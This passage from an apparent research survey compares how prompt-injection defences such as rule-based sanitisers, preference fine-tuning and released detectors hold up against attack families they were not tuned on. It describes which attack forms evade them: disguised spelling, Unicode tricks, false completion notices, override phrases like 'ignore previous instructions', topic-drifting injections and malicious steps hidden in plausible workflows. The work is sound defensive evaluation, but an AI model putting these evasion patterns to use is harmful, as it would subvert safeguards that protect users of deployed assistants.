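| Held-out | Other Unicode tricks | 34.9% (answers lost) |
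| Held-out | Commands in disguised spelling | 15.5% |
| Held-out | Filler that repeats the option's name and description | 21.1% |
| Held-out | New neutral filler | 22.0% (answers lost) |

Most families have five templates or fewer, so these averages depend on which templates were chosen. The five newly worded commands have success rates from 27% to 45% against v1, and five others could have given a noticeably different average. Success also varies with the carrier text. On average, the sentence attacks succeed on 52.0% of the non-English items but on only 12.7% of items from a 12-option task that v1 had not been trained on.

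Language models wrote all the texts and their labels, and real tickets would be messier. In *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), another study of Laya, a word-count model came within 0.7 points of the best Laya variant on one synthetic task. This suggests that a model can predict many of the answers in such data from vocabulary alone.

Injections also work differently here than on an assistant that follows instructions, because a sentence has to name or describe an option to have much effect. A command that named no option moved the released Laya to the attacker's choice on 5.2% of items, compared with 1.9% for an unrelated word. A harmless mention of the option, such as a remark that the team of that name is on holiday, worked on 40.4%, and a sentence denying that the option was the answer worked on 31.9%. The same pattern holds for the fine-tuned v1, though it is harder to mislead (13.8% for the harmless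 mention and 3.4% for the denial). The tuned and held-out sentence attacks therefore share a feature that a defence could learn.

### A sanitiser frozen before the test

The sanitiser removes invisible spaces, replaces Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters and collapses a word that appears three times in a row. It also deletes any sentence that matches a list of phrases such as "override" or "the correct label". Before producing any results on held-out attacks, Khan and P recorded a hash of these rules, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the code. The final code has the same hash, so if their record is accurate, they did not adjust the rules afterwards.

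In the table below, the tuned sentences are commands and inserted option names. The held-out sentences are newly worded commands, imitated markup and claims of confirmation. The newly worded commands belong to a known family and differ only in template.

| Families | v1 alone | With the sanitiser | Relative cut | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned sentences | 22.9% | 6.5% | 72% | |
| Held-out sentences | 36.8% | 27.0% | 27% | 0.37 |
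| Disguised spelling | 15.5% | 11.3% | 27% | 0.38 |
| Descriptions and decoys | 6.1% | 6.8% | −11% | −0.16 |
| Both held-out kinds of filler | 21.6% | 21.4% | under 1% | 0.01 |

Held-out sentences succeeded 13.9 points more often than tuned ones without the sanitiser and 20.5 points more often with it, so the second gap alone overstates the failure to generalise. But the ratio of 0.37 is still low. On the released Laya, the same code cut the success rate of tuned sentences by 82% and that of held-out ones by 26%, a ratio of 0.31. The sanitiser did not reduce accuracy on harmless items.

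According to the abstract, the sanitiser cut the success of the attacks it was tuned on by 72%, but that figure covers only two of the four tuned families. On the other two, character noise and neutral filler, average success fell by about a third, from 17.5% to 12.0%. The sanitiser has no rule against filler, so most of that reduction probably came from character noise. The sanitiser also cut the success of the held-out Unicode tricks by about a third, from 34.9% to 23.7%. Some of those tricks are probably heavier versions of the tuned noise, for example an invisible space after every character instead of after 30% of them.

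Another defence in the study suggests that the held-out sentences are not simply harder to stop. It renames the options A, B, C and so on before Laya receives them, so a name planted in the text matches no option. The method does not depend on any particular attack examples, and it cut attack success about as much on held-out sentences (29%) as on tuned ones (28%). It is a weak defence, though, and it made descriptions and decoys more successful (15.5%, up from 6.1%).

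Khan and P also wrote a broader sanitiser with the held-out families in mind, and they label its results "informed" to keep them separate. It cuts tuned sentences by 52%, held-out sentences by 58% and Unicode tricks by 96%. Rules of this kind can catch much of what the frozen sanitiser misses, once their author knows what to look for. The transfer ratio on sentences is 1.10, which would look like perfect generalisation to a reader who did not know that the designers had seen the test families.

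The same concern applies, more weakly, to the frozen version. Its authors wrote the held-out families themselves and knew them all when they chose the rules. The hash shows that they did not revise the code in response to results, but this knowledge could still have influenced the rules. Having a second team write the held-out attacks would have removed the doubt, and might have produced quite different numbers.

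### Fine-tuning on the same four families

Khan and P's other main defence changed the model's weights. They fine-tuned the released Laya on the 2,818 examples used for v1 and 761 more that contained attacks from the tuned families. They fine-tuned a control on the same examples without the attacks, so a difference between the two models should come from the attacks.

| Families | Control | Trained on the four tuned families | Relative cut | Transfer ratio |
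|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned sentences | 20.0% | 0.4% | 98% | |
| Held-out sentences | 33.4% | 3.4% | 90% | 0.92 |
| Disguised spelling, filler that names the option | 15.1% | 6.6% | 56% | 0.57 |
| Descriptions and decoys | 5.0% | 2.9% | 42% | 0.43 |
| Unicode tricks, new neutral filler | 25.4% | 20.2% | 20% | 0.21 |

Fine-tuning generalised to new sentences far better than the sanitiser's rules did. Accuracy on harmless items was 1.9 points lower than in the control, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

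The 0.21 in the last row is harder to interpret because that row combines two families with different results. Success fell by 3.0 points on Unicode tricks, from roughly 35%, and by 7.4 points on new filler, from roughly 17%. The ratio also compares these families with tuned sentences, which they hardly resemble. It rises to about 0.55 when the comparison is with the tuned character noise and filler, where training cut success by only 37%, or 6.2 points from about 16.6%. This suggests the model had learned little resistance to character noise of either kind, rather than memorising the tuned kind and failing on the new one.

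This makes sense given how character edits cause errors. Across 16 such edits, the share of right answers lost rises closely with the number of extra tokens the text breaks into (a rank correlation of 0.96 for v1). A model can learn to ignore an added sentence, but an edit that breaks up the whole text leaves no separate part to ignore.

Khan and P then trained four more models, each on a single tuned attack family. The figures are the percentage-point drops in attack success compared with the control.

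| Trained on | Same family | Held-out sentences | Unicode tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 22.1 | 30.0 | 2.2 |
| Inserted option names | 19.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| Character noise | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Neutral filler | 8.9 | 15.8 | 1.8 |

Training on commands alone protected against held-out sentences as well as training on all four families did. Training on inserted option names did nearly as well, although a name alone contains no command. Khan and P conclude that the surface form (a sentence in the text that names an option) transfers, not the particular template. Before the runs, they had predicted in writing that training on one family would help with that family and little else.

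The model trained on neutral filler complicates Khan and P's explanation. Its extra examples contain no instruction, yet it cut the success of held-out sentences by 15.8 points, about half. It may have learned to discount whatever someone attaches to the original text. In the examples that Khan and P print, the sentence attacks all come at the end, so discounting the end would help against all of them. They also moved one injection to the start and the middle of the text, but report the results only for models without this training. Testing those positions on the fine-tuned models would help show whether the models respond to the option's name or to the injection's position.

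All the models share one architecture, and each defended model was trained only once. A second run of v1 changed the family scores by 1.1 points on average, so the 30-point reductions are far larger than that noise, but differences of a point or two between the single-family models are not. The paper is inconsistent about whether the planned runs were completed. The abstract says several did not take place, while the limitations section says every planned pipeline finished, then lists experiments that were never run, including second runs of the defended models and gradient-based attacks.

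These figures are also averages over fixed strings. An attacker who could pick the best of 34 held-out strings for each item would succeed on 84% of items against v1 with the sanitiser and on 58% against the model trained on all four families.

### Deleting the option names

Khan and P also tested checks that don't change the text or the weights and are used only to decide whether to trust an answer. The most successful one deletes every option name from the text, runs the model again and measures how far the probabilities move. If an injected name caused the answer, removing it should change the probabilities a lot.

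The researchers scored the check by comparing successful attacks with the same items unattacked. The AUC on v1 was 0.95 for held-out attacks that use sentences, decoys or option-naming filler, and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for held-out attacks that use Unicode tricks or new neutral filler. On the tuned families it averaged 0.82. The check did better on the first held-out group than on the tuned families because two of the four tuned families contain no option name. Here, performance depends on whether the attack relies on an option name, and the division into tuned and held-out families predicts very little.

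With a threshold fixed on harmless text, the check flagged 68% of successful tuned attacks and 67% of held-out ones, but it raised more false alarms than intended on new kinds of text. The model's own confidence was a better signal for Unicode tricks and filler (0.84), so an application could combine the two. The check requires knowing in advance which names an attacker has to use. Laya's options provide such a list, but an email assistant that can take on any task has none.

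### Two detectors that lost almost nothing

Some detectors perform almost as well on new attack families. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from left-out families. The queries in the four families tested differ in structure and in how they are produced: by paraphrasing, by optimisation against a stand-in model, by a trained attack agent or by random mutation.

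However, AdvGuard's graph classifier never receives the text. The detector links each new query in a session to the earlier query closest in meaning, if the two are similar enough, and these links form a graph. The classifier uses only the strength of the links and the way they connect. An attacker who keeps rephrasing a request for the system prompt produces a long run of similar queries by any of the four methods. So although the families' texts are new, the features the classifier uses are much alike across families. AdvGuard also offers little against an injection that arrives once, in a single email, because it uses the graph only after 30 linked queries. The developers exclude attacks delivered through documents and tools.

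Attacks and harmless prompts also came from different sources. The harmless ones are from public collections of material such as maths problems, sentiment examples and questions about passages, and many are unrelated to one another. Catching the attacks takes very little learning under these conditions. The developers tried a fixed rule that flags any group of linked queries whose similarities add up to 0.5 or more. It caught 99.91% of attacks mixed into each of three conversation datasets, but also flagged 29.5% to 68.6% of the harmless queries.

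The hard part is therefore to avoid flagging ordinary conversations that keep returning to a topic. The leave-one-family-out test does not check this on new material, because its harmless prompts come from a single pool split into training, validation and test sets. When the developers mixed all four attack families into WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, AdvGuard flagged 3.4% of the harmless queries, compared with none in the leave-one-family-out test.

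In tests on attacks with other goals, AdvGuard also caught 93.65% of jailbreak queries and 94.31% of prompt injections, with false-positive rates of 10.1% and 4.4%. The paper reports identical detection rates for LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit in the same comparison, and does not explain the match.

*AlignSentinel* tests its detector on benchmarks that other researchers built, a harder test than transfer between its own domains. The detector relates an input to the instruction that outranks it, for example a tool's response to the user's request. For every pair of tokens from the two texts, it takes the attention values from all the model's layers and attention heads. A small neural network then classifies the input as containing a conflicting instruction, a compatible one or none. One version averages the values over all pairs before the network receives them, while the other processes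 each pair first.

OpenPromptInjection includes five attacks: a plain instruction, one set off by escape characters, one preceded by an order to ignore earlier text, one preceded by a false notice of completion, and a combination of these. On 100 sampled examples, the pairwise version missed at most 5% of attacks and flagged at most 6% of harmless inputs. The averaging version missed no attacks but flagged between 3% and 15% of harmless inputs, depending on the model. Results varied little between attacks.

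The five attack structures in this test are closer to the training injections than a reader might expect from their names. The training injections are instructions that follow a normal tool response or replace it, much like the plain attack. The other four attacks add separators or familiar phrases, which if anything make the injection easier to notice. None of them encodes the instruction or turns it into a claim that someone has already approved the action.

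The detector could have done better on its own benchmark by recognising writing style, since GPT-4o wrote the conflicting tool responses and the harmless ones in separate requests, and each kind may have its own style. That cannot explain its success on OpenPromptInjection, which other people built. But the harmless inputs in that benchmark contain no instructions, as *AlignSentinel* itself points out, so a detector can do well there by flagging any instruction at all.

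IHEval is a better test in this respect, because its harmless inputs also contain instructions and come from the same benchmark as its attacks. The detector made almost no errors on the part about tool use. On the part about following rules, which consists of direct injections, the averaging version missed 10% to 16% of attacks and the pairwise version 4% to 10%. On the home benchmark, both had missed at most 2% of direct injections, averaged across domains. The transfer ratios lie between 0.85 and 0.97, so the loss is small, but it appears where the structure changed most. The researchers attribute the errors to differences in structure and domain. A system prompt in IHEval often consists of a single rule, such as a ban on commas, whereas the ones in training describe an agent and give it several rules.

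### The same attacks before and after tuning

Another way to separate novelty from difficulty is to keep the attacks fixed and change the training. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* does this with injections that wait for a trigger. None of the released detectors it examines was trained with such attacks in scope. The researchers measured the share of these attacks each detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate, then retrained the detector on this kind of attack and measured again. The last column divides the rate before retraining by the rate after.

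| Detector | As released | Retrained | Before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 52.7% | 87.8% | 0.60 |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 89.5% | 0.45 |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 99.2% | 0.14 |

Every detector catches most of these attacks after training on them, so lack of exposure explains the low initial rates better than difficulty does. Retraining presumably also included harmless text from the benchmark's sources, so exposure to the attacks may not explain all of the improvement.

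The initial detection rates are also poor predictors of how well the detectors protect an agent in use. As released, PIShield caught the fewest attacks in this test but protected a working agent best, reducing attack success from 34.3% to 9.7%. Retraining Prompt-Guard-2 lowered attack success on the same agent from 22.7% to 7.5%. The researchers describe the gains from retraining as "strictly in-distribution", so these gains do not show that the retrained detectors would recognise another unfamiliar structure.

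## Language models fine-tuned to resist injection

In Khan and P's tests, fine-tuning carried over to new sentence attacks far better than hand-written rules did, but their model only picks from named options. Developers of general assistants use the same approach on models that write free text and call tools, where an attacker can inject instructions to do almost anything.

### Separate fields and preference training

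StruQ is the earlier of the two best-known methods. Its front end puts the trusted instruction in one field and the email or web page in a separate data field, marks the boundary with reserved tokens, and stops attackers from inserting those tokens in their own text. The developers then fine-tune the model on clean inputs and on inputs with a simulated injection in the data field. The training target is always the correct response to the trusted instruction.

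SecAlign adds the wrong response. Suppose the input $x$ is a request to summarise the supplier's email, with the planted line about Monday's notes. The developers prepare two answers: $y_{\text{correct}}$ is the summary, and $y_{\text{target}}$ is what the model would write if it obeyed the planted line. Training makes the model prefer the first to the second. The loss, which *LocalAlign* gives in a longer form, is

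$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_{\text{correct}}) - r(y_{\text{target}})\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences between the two probabilities count. At the start, both copies give the same probabilities, so both values of $r$ are zero and the loss is about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the summary and halves that of the other answer, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.626. The formula has no term for how the attacker built the injection, so anything the model learns about the injection's structure comes from the examples.

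Those examples were narrow because both methods relied on templates and a small set of fixed goals. *LocalAlign* gives an example in which the model must classify a forecast as sunny or cloudy by answering true or false, while the injected command asks for a multiplication whose result is 98. Meta-SecAlign, a later version, places the injection at random positions, which removes one shortcut, and trains on the model's own responses.

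The table shows attack success on Llama-3.1-8B with test instructions from the same source as the training data. The middle column gives results for the most successful of five hand-written attacks, the same five constructions that OpenPromptInjection uses. The last column gives results for GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes the attacker's answer likely.

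| Defence | Best hand-written attack | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 26.9% |
| StruQ | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| LocalAlign | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the three defences trained on strings found by search, so GCG is a held-out structure for all of them. StruQ cut the success of the hand-written attacks by 90% and that of GCG by 39%, a transfer ratio of 0.44. Meta-SecAlign's protection was no weaker against GCG than against the hand-written attacks. Preference training therefore seems to have generalised better than StruQ's training, although the test was easy. Every attack asked the model to print "Hacked!", and the search string worked on only about a quarter of the inputs even without a defence.

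Developers could put such strings in the training data, but this would take too much computation to be practical. *LocalAlign* estimates almost 32,000 GPU-hours, compared with about five for ordinary fine-tuning.

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, from 2024, extends the idea of separate fields to several levels of authority, such as system messages, user messages and tool outputs, and trains the model to put the higher level first. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a later method built on it, Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), on four models of seven or eight billion parameters. ISE reduced the success rate of a plain command from the attacker from 83.0% to 15.8%. But it only reduced the success rate of TopicAttack, in which the text gradually moves from its original subject to the injected instruction, from 89.3% to 77.5%, a transfer ratio of 0.16 relative to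 the plain command. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the blurred boundary between the injection and its surroundings, which makes it hard for the model to tell which part has priority.

Eric Wallace, the lead author of the OpenAI paper, has since worked on generated attacks instead of fixed ones. In 2026 he worked with others on GPT-Red, which *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes as an attacker that learns by playing against a pool of defenders and supplies the attacks it finds as training material.

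### Familiar attack forms on unfamiliar tasks

*LocalAlign* also tests its defences on six datasets outside the training distribution. The documents, the users' tasks and the attackers' goals are different, but the five attack forms are the same as before, so a drop in protection cannot come from new forms. The table gives the most successful of the five attack forms on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test data | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign |
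|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several passages) | 74.0% | 44.0% | 8.0% |
| Qasper (questions on scientific papers) | 83.0% | 45.0% | 7.0% |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 81.1% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 90.4% | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| SEP (commands placed in data) | 91.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenPromptInjection | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Meta-SecAlign keeps nearly all of its protection on the last two datasets but loses more than half of it on the first two, where the transfer ratios are 0.41 and 0.47. Changing the task and goal reduced protection more here than switching to GCG did, even though the earlier ordering ranks a new goal in an old template as the least novel change. An evaluator who varies only the attack's structure could miss a failure this large.

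The proposed explanation is that the injections used in training ask for answers too unlike the right one. If the user asks which product suits them best and the right answer is "Product 1", an attacker may inject a command to answer "Product 3", which is the same kind of answer. A model trained to reject "98" in place of "true" has had no practice with such cases. LocalAlign therefore uses a language model to write a new injected command for each training example. The command must be the same broad type of task as the user's request, be answerable from the same text, and lead to a different answer. Training gives more weight to examples where the wrong answer is nearly as likely as the right one.

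Replacing these examples with the standard SecAlign ones raised attack success from 8% to 24% on HotpotQA, from 7% to 27% on Qasper and from zero to 21.5% on InjecAgent. This is good evidence that the generated commands help, but the evidence that they help because the two answers are close is weaker. Across 6,133 examples, the distance between the two answers had a correlation of only −0.22 with the likelihood of the attacker's answer, so distance accounts for about 5% of the variation.

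Which datasets cause trouble also depends on the model. On Qwen3-4B, Meta-SecAlign did worst on InjecAgent, where attacks still succeeded 43.5% of the time.

LocalAlign also better resisted an attacker model trained against each defence, which succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 65.0% against Meta-SecAlign. It did little against documents that contain false information but no command. These attacks succeeded 52.6% of the time with LocalAlign and 60.0% on the undefended model. They fall outside prompt injection as defined here, but they show a limit of the training. A supplier's email stating that the IT department has approved the transfer of the notes falls somewhere between false information and a command.

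### New wording and new input channels

Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026), in *TRACER*, used the same three attack families in training and testing but varied how the attacks reached the model. The families were an alternative chain of reasoning, a supposedly verified answer, and an explicit order to disregard earlier reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a school maths problem, let it answer, then showed it the attack and asked for a second answer. An attack succeeds if the model answers correctly before seeing it and incorrectly afterwards, so text that merely confuses the model counts too.

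The defence, TRACER, rewards the model for keeping a correct answer when the added material is invalid and for revising a wrong one when the material is sound. It also penalises departures from the key steps of the original solution. The test uses new maths problems, and one set of attacks uses paraphrases and templates absent from the training data. Training on attacks inside retrieved documents cut the success rate of the original wordings from 65.5% to 6.1% and that of the new ones from 62.7% to 10.0%, a transfer ratio of 0.93. Memorisation of exact strings therefore cannot explain the drop. The new wordings come from the attack families used in training, so the test does not show how the model would handle a new family, and Mishra and colleagues do not claim that it does.

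Their tests on new input channels are more demanding. They inserted the same attack strings as a follow-up message, a retrieved document, a tool's output or a message from another agent. Each row of the table represents a separately trained model.

| Channel used in training | Follow-up message | Retrieved document | Tool output | Agent message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 65.5% | 59.4% | 46.5% |
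| Retrieved document | 14.5% | 6.1% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| Tool output | 20.0% | 20.2% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Agent message | 19.6% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 18.4% |
| Document and tool output | 11.3% | 5.2% | 21.7% | 17.5% |

Training on documents gave the lowest attack success on documents but transferred least to other attack forms, with transfer ratios from 0.47 on agent messages to 0.72 on follow-up messages. Training on tool outputs had ratios of 0.69 to 0.93. Oddly, the model trained on agent messages resisted attacks in documents better than attacks in agent messages. Each figure comes from about 160 problems and apparently one training run, so differences of a few points may be noise, but the gap between 6.1% and 26.5% is too large to be noise.

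A model trained only on follow-up messages can do much worse on retrieved documents. Across six snapshots from such training, attack success averaged 18% on follow-up messages and 53% when the same strings came as retrieved documents. Some of this gap existed before training, since documents are also the more dangerous channel for the untrained model. After adjusting for that, the transfer ratio is still only about 0.34. Mishra and colleagues suspect that documents carry more apparent authority, but note that formatting and position change along with the channel.

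A model fine-tuned to resist injections in chat messages may have little protection when a search tool returns the same words. For someone deploying an email assistant, this weakness matters more than the paraphrase result.

### From plain commands to disguised ones

An attacker who knows that a model has learned to ignore plain commands will probably disguise them. In *DRIP*, Liu, Lin and Dong (2025) trained only on plain commands, but their tests include GCG strings and attacks with added phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a false claim that the task is complete.

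Liu and colleagues also removed a shortcut from their training data. Their original dataset took users' tasks from SQuAD and injected tasks from Alpaca, so a model could have separated them by style alone. They replaced the injected tasks with others from SQuAD, so that an instruction can be the real task in one example and an injection in another. They also inserted the injections at the start, middle and end of the text equally often. The model therefore can't tell from an instruction's wording or its position in the text whether to follow it, and has to use the field in which the instruction appears.

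DRIP also changes the network. One added layer shifts the representation of every token in the data field to make the model less likely to treat it as a command, and a second path carries the trusted instruction directly to the output. Liu and colleagues report a 66% lower success rate for adaptive attacks than with earlier defences, including StruQ and SecAlign. It is hard to say how much of this reduction comes from the training data and how much from the changes to the network. The hand-written test attacks also differ only modestly from the training attacks, as they did for *AlignSentinel*.

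The benefit may depend on the underlying model. When Yang and colleagues retrained DRIP on their own data, it cut attack success on InjecAgent from 29.9% to 7.8% with Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it from 22.1% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-7B.

Chang and colleagues took the opposite approach and made the training attacks as varied as they could. They used GPT-4.1 to write injected instructions meant to divert the model from its job, extract private information or make it produce harmful content. Those meant to divert it range from requests close to the assistant's intended subject to unrelated ones. They inserted the instructions in user messages, external data, both together and otherwise empty prompts. The test instructions have the same three aims, but none of them appear in the training data.

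Their method, InstruCoT, also trains the model to write an analysis before each answer. The model lists every instruction in its input, judges whether each one conflicts with the system prompt, and decides which to follow. A comparison model was trained without this analysis to measure its effect. The figures below are success rates for attacks typed in directly, averaged over four language models and converted from the paper's defence rates.

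| Attack | No defence | Trained without analysis | Trained with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 83.0% | 23.1% | 3.3% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 77.4% | 20.6% | 2.7% |
| False notice of completion | 94.2% | 66.0% | 1.5% |
| Combination of these forms | 94.7% | 39.5% | 3.8% |
| TopicAttack | 89.3% | 78.2% | 29.7% |

Without the analysis, varied training data gave useful protection against plain commands but hardly any against TopicAttack, with a transfer ratio of 0.17. Adding the analysis raised the ratio to 0.70. It also helped when the attack arrived in external data, reducing TopicAttack's success rate from 84.9% to 12.3%. However, the model takes longer to respond because it has to write out its reasoning before every answer.

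Meta-SecAlign looks much weaker against direct attacks than indirect ones in these tests (49.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.1%). The model is trained to follow commands in the user's field and ignore those in the data field, so following a direct attack placed in the user's field is not a failure to generalise.

### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

Yang and colleagues argue that models trained on a fixed set of attacks written in advance, however varied, learn to associate injections with two signs, an instruction foreign to the task and a demand for immediate action. To test this, they rewrote by hand 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle office work, banking, travel and messaging. They kept each attack's goal, position and target tool, but presented the malicious step as part of a plausible workflow, after several reasonable steps. In the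 supplier's email, this could be a delivery procedure in which the assistant checks the dates, updates the calendar and finally files Monday's notes at an outside address.

After the 48 attacks were rewritten, their success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 6.2% (three attacks) to 20.8% (ten). The rise was larger for PIGuard, a detector (14.6% to 33.3%), and for TSGuard, a guard model that checks individual steps (8.3% to 54.2%). Against the rewritten attacks, TSGuard did barely better than no defence. This experiment isolates the effect of attack structure better than most, but 48 attacks is a small sample, and the rewritten attacks may have succeeded more often because they were more persuasive.

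CoDeL, the paper's own defence, trains an agent against an attacker that changes as the agent does. In each round, a search procedure uses the language model GLM-5.2 to write attacks for every task, runs them against the current agent, and concentrates on the ones that succeed. It favours attacks that take effect only after the agent has carried on normally for several steps. The agent then trains on the cases where it failed. It gains 2 points for a step that refuses the attack and loses 8 for one that carries it out, with a separate score for progress on the user's task. Training runs for up to 12 rounds.

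On AgentDojo, CoDeL reduced the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4% to 4.2%, compared with 6.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Yang and colleagues split AgentDojo by user instruction, so the test set has new tasks but not necessarily new attack forms. Two other suites, AutoDojo and ASPI, contain attacks that were absent from CoDeL's tuning and that adapt to the defence under test.

| Test suite | Meta-SecAlign | CoDeL |
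|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| AutoDojo | 18.9% | 8.1% |
| ASPI | 17.5% | 12.4% |

CoDeL does better than Meta-SecAlign on both unseen suites, and clearly so on AutoDojo. This comparison has three limitations. Both suites are built on AgentDojo, so they test new attacks in familiar surroundings. Yang and colleagues retrained Meta-SecAlign on their own data, and the released version might score differently. They also don't report undefended rates for the two suites, so the results don't show how much protection either defence kept.

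A third test set, LatentDojo, contains 132 attacks in which the harmful step comes late. CoDeL does best there too, but the attacks come from its own search procedure. The defender had trained on other attacks from that procedure, though not on these, so this is closer to an in-distribution test.

Low attack success can also mean that an agent often fails at its ordinary tasks. SecOPD, another fine-tuned defence in the comparison, held attack success on AgentDojo to 4.6%, but completed only 27.3% of the tasks without an attack. The undefended model completed 63.2%, Meta-SecAlign 45.6% and CoDeL 77.9%.

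### Wider coverage or real transfer

More varied training can lower attack success either because it included more of the attack forms in the test or because the model learned something that applies to forms it was not trained on. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to test on forms that neither the narrow nor the broad training included.

Mishra and colleagues' channel experiment comes closest. They trained models on attacks in documents, in tool outputs, or in both, but never on attacks in follow-up or agent messages. On those two untrained channels, attack success averaged 20.5% after training on documents, 17.9% after tool outputs and 14.4% after both. Adding a second channel seems to have helped, but the gain over tool outputs alone could be due to chance. The model trained on both channels also did worse on tool outputs (21.7%) than the one trained on tool outputs alone (15.0%).

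CoDeL's evidence is harder to interpret. When Yang and colleagues froze the attacker and trained on AgentDojo's original attacks, the attack success rate during training fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero. On the test tasks it was still 9.7%, compared with 4.2% for the version with a changing attacker. A model evidently reaches a point where it can learn nothing more from a fixed set of attacks. But this comparison used AgentDojo, where better coverage of familiar attack forms could explain the difference. Running the frozen-attacker version on AutoDojo would have shown whether the changing attacker improves transfer.

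How a model learns to handle an attack seems to matter at least as much as how many forms of attack it has seen. Khan and P found that training on commands alone protected against new sentences as well as training on all four of their attack families. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a model trained on varied data was almost defenceless against TopicAttack until training also made it examine each instruction separately.

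These models probably learn to set aside instructions that stand apart from the user's task, whatever phrase introduces them. That would explain why protection carries over well to paraphrases and to added phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but poorly to attacks that work the instruction into the topic or the workflow. Broader training has reduced this weakness but not removed it. Even with the instruction-by-instruction analysis, three in ten direct TopicAttack attempts succeeded.

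## Released defences checked against benchmarks and training data

In most of the tests so far, the evaluator chose the defence's training data. A company that downloads a finished detector can't do this and usually judges the detector by its benchmark scores. A high score may only mean that the developers trained the detector on that benchmark or a very similar one. To check, an evaluator can run the detector on several benchmarks and, if the developers have published the training data, search it for examples from the benchmark or similar ones.

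*Passing the Test You Trained On* does both. Its author, Zhuowen Liu, tested fifteen released detectors on tool outputs, meaning the records, lists and confirmations that an agent's tools return. Detectors inside agents have to screen such text, but most benchmarks contain little of it. The detectors range from classifiers released in 2023 to models built for agents in 2026, and they include the ProtectAI-v2 and Prompt-Guard-2 classifiers that Biswas examined. Liu also prompted two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to act as judges. Each was given the user's request and one tool output, and had to decide whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for.

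### Tool outputs with known labels

Measuring false alarms requires tool outputs that are certain to be harmless. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for every user task, such as a request to change a password and pay a bill in its simulated bank. Liu's code runs these calls directly, without a language model, and records what each tool returns. Every output is harmless because no attack has been planted in the simulated data. This gave 339 outputs from 97 tasks.

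To get injected outputs, Liu put an attack in every place where AgentDojo lets an outsider write, such as the description of a calendar event, and ran the same calls again. The outputs that contain injected text are those that differ from the clean run. Liu also tried searching the outputs for the attack string, but AgentDojo formats its outputs in YAML, which wraps long lines differently, so the search labelled every output containing one particular attack as harmless. Each correct detection of that attack would then have counted as a false alarm.

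The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and supplied another 1,533 harmless outputs. It has no attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write on a marketplace. The third benchmark was BIPIA.

Both agent benchmarks return synthetic records, which are cleaner than real web pages and documents. Replaying only perfect calls also leaves out the error messages that a working agent's wrong calls produce. Attacks placed in customer reviews instead of product names might have favoured other detectors.

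### Detection on three benchmarks

The table gives detection at 1% false positives for seven of the detectors and both judges.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
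| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo, where it misses nearly every attack, at least when false alarms have to be rare. Results also differ between the two agent benchmarks, with Prismor doing well on one and Sheltron on the other.

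Liu measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the detectors in pairs. It is 1 if two benchmarks put every pair in the same order, −1 if they reverse every pair, and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo it is 0.01, so the better of two detectors on one benchmark is also better on the other about half the time. It is 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, none of these values differs significantly from zero, but a moderate correlation remains possible. Several detectors catch almost no attacks on at least one benchmark, so their order at the bottom of that ranking is probably noise.

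False alarms were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. Because one false alarm is enough to stop a task, this would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a message containing only "Password updated." ProtectAI-v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench, so a low false-positive rate on prose does not guarantee a low rate on an agent's outputs. Horizon-Labs flagged none on AgentDojo and 0.7% on τ-bench.

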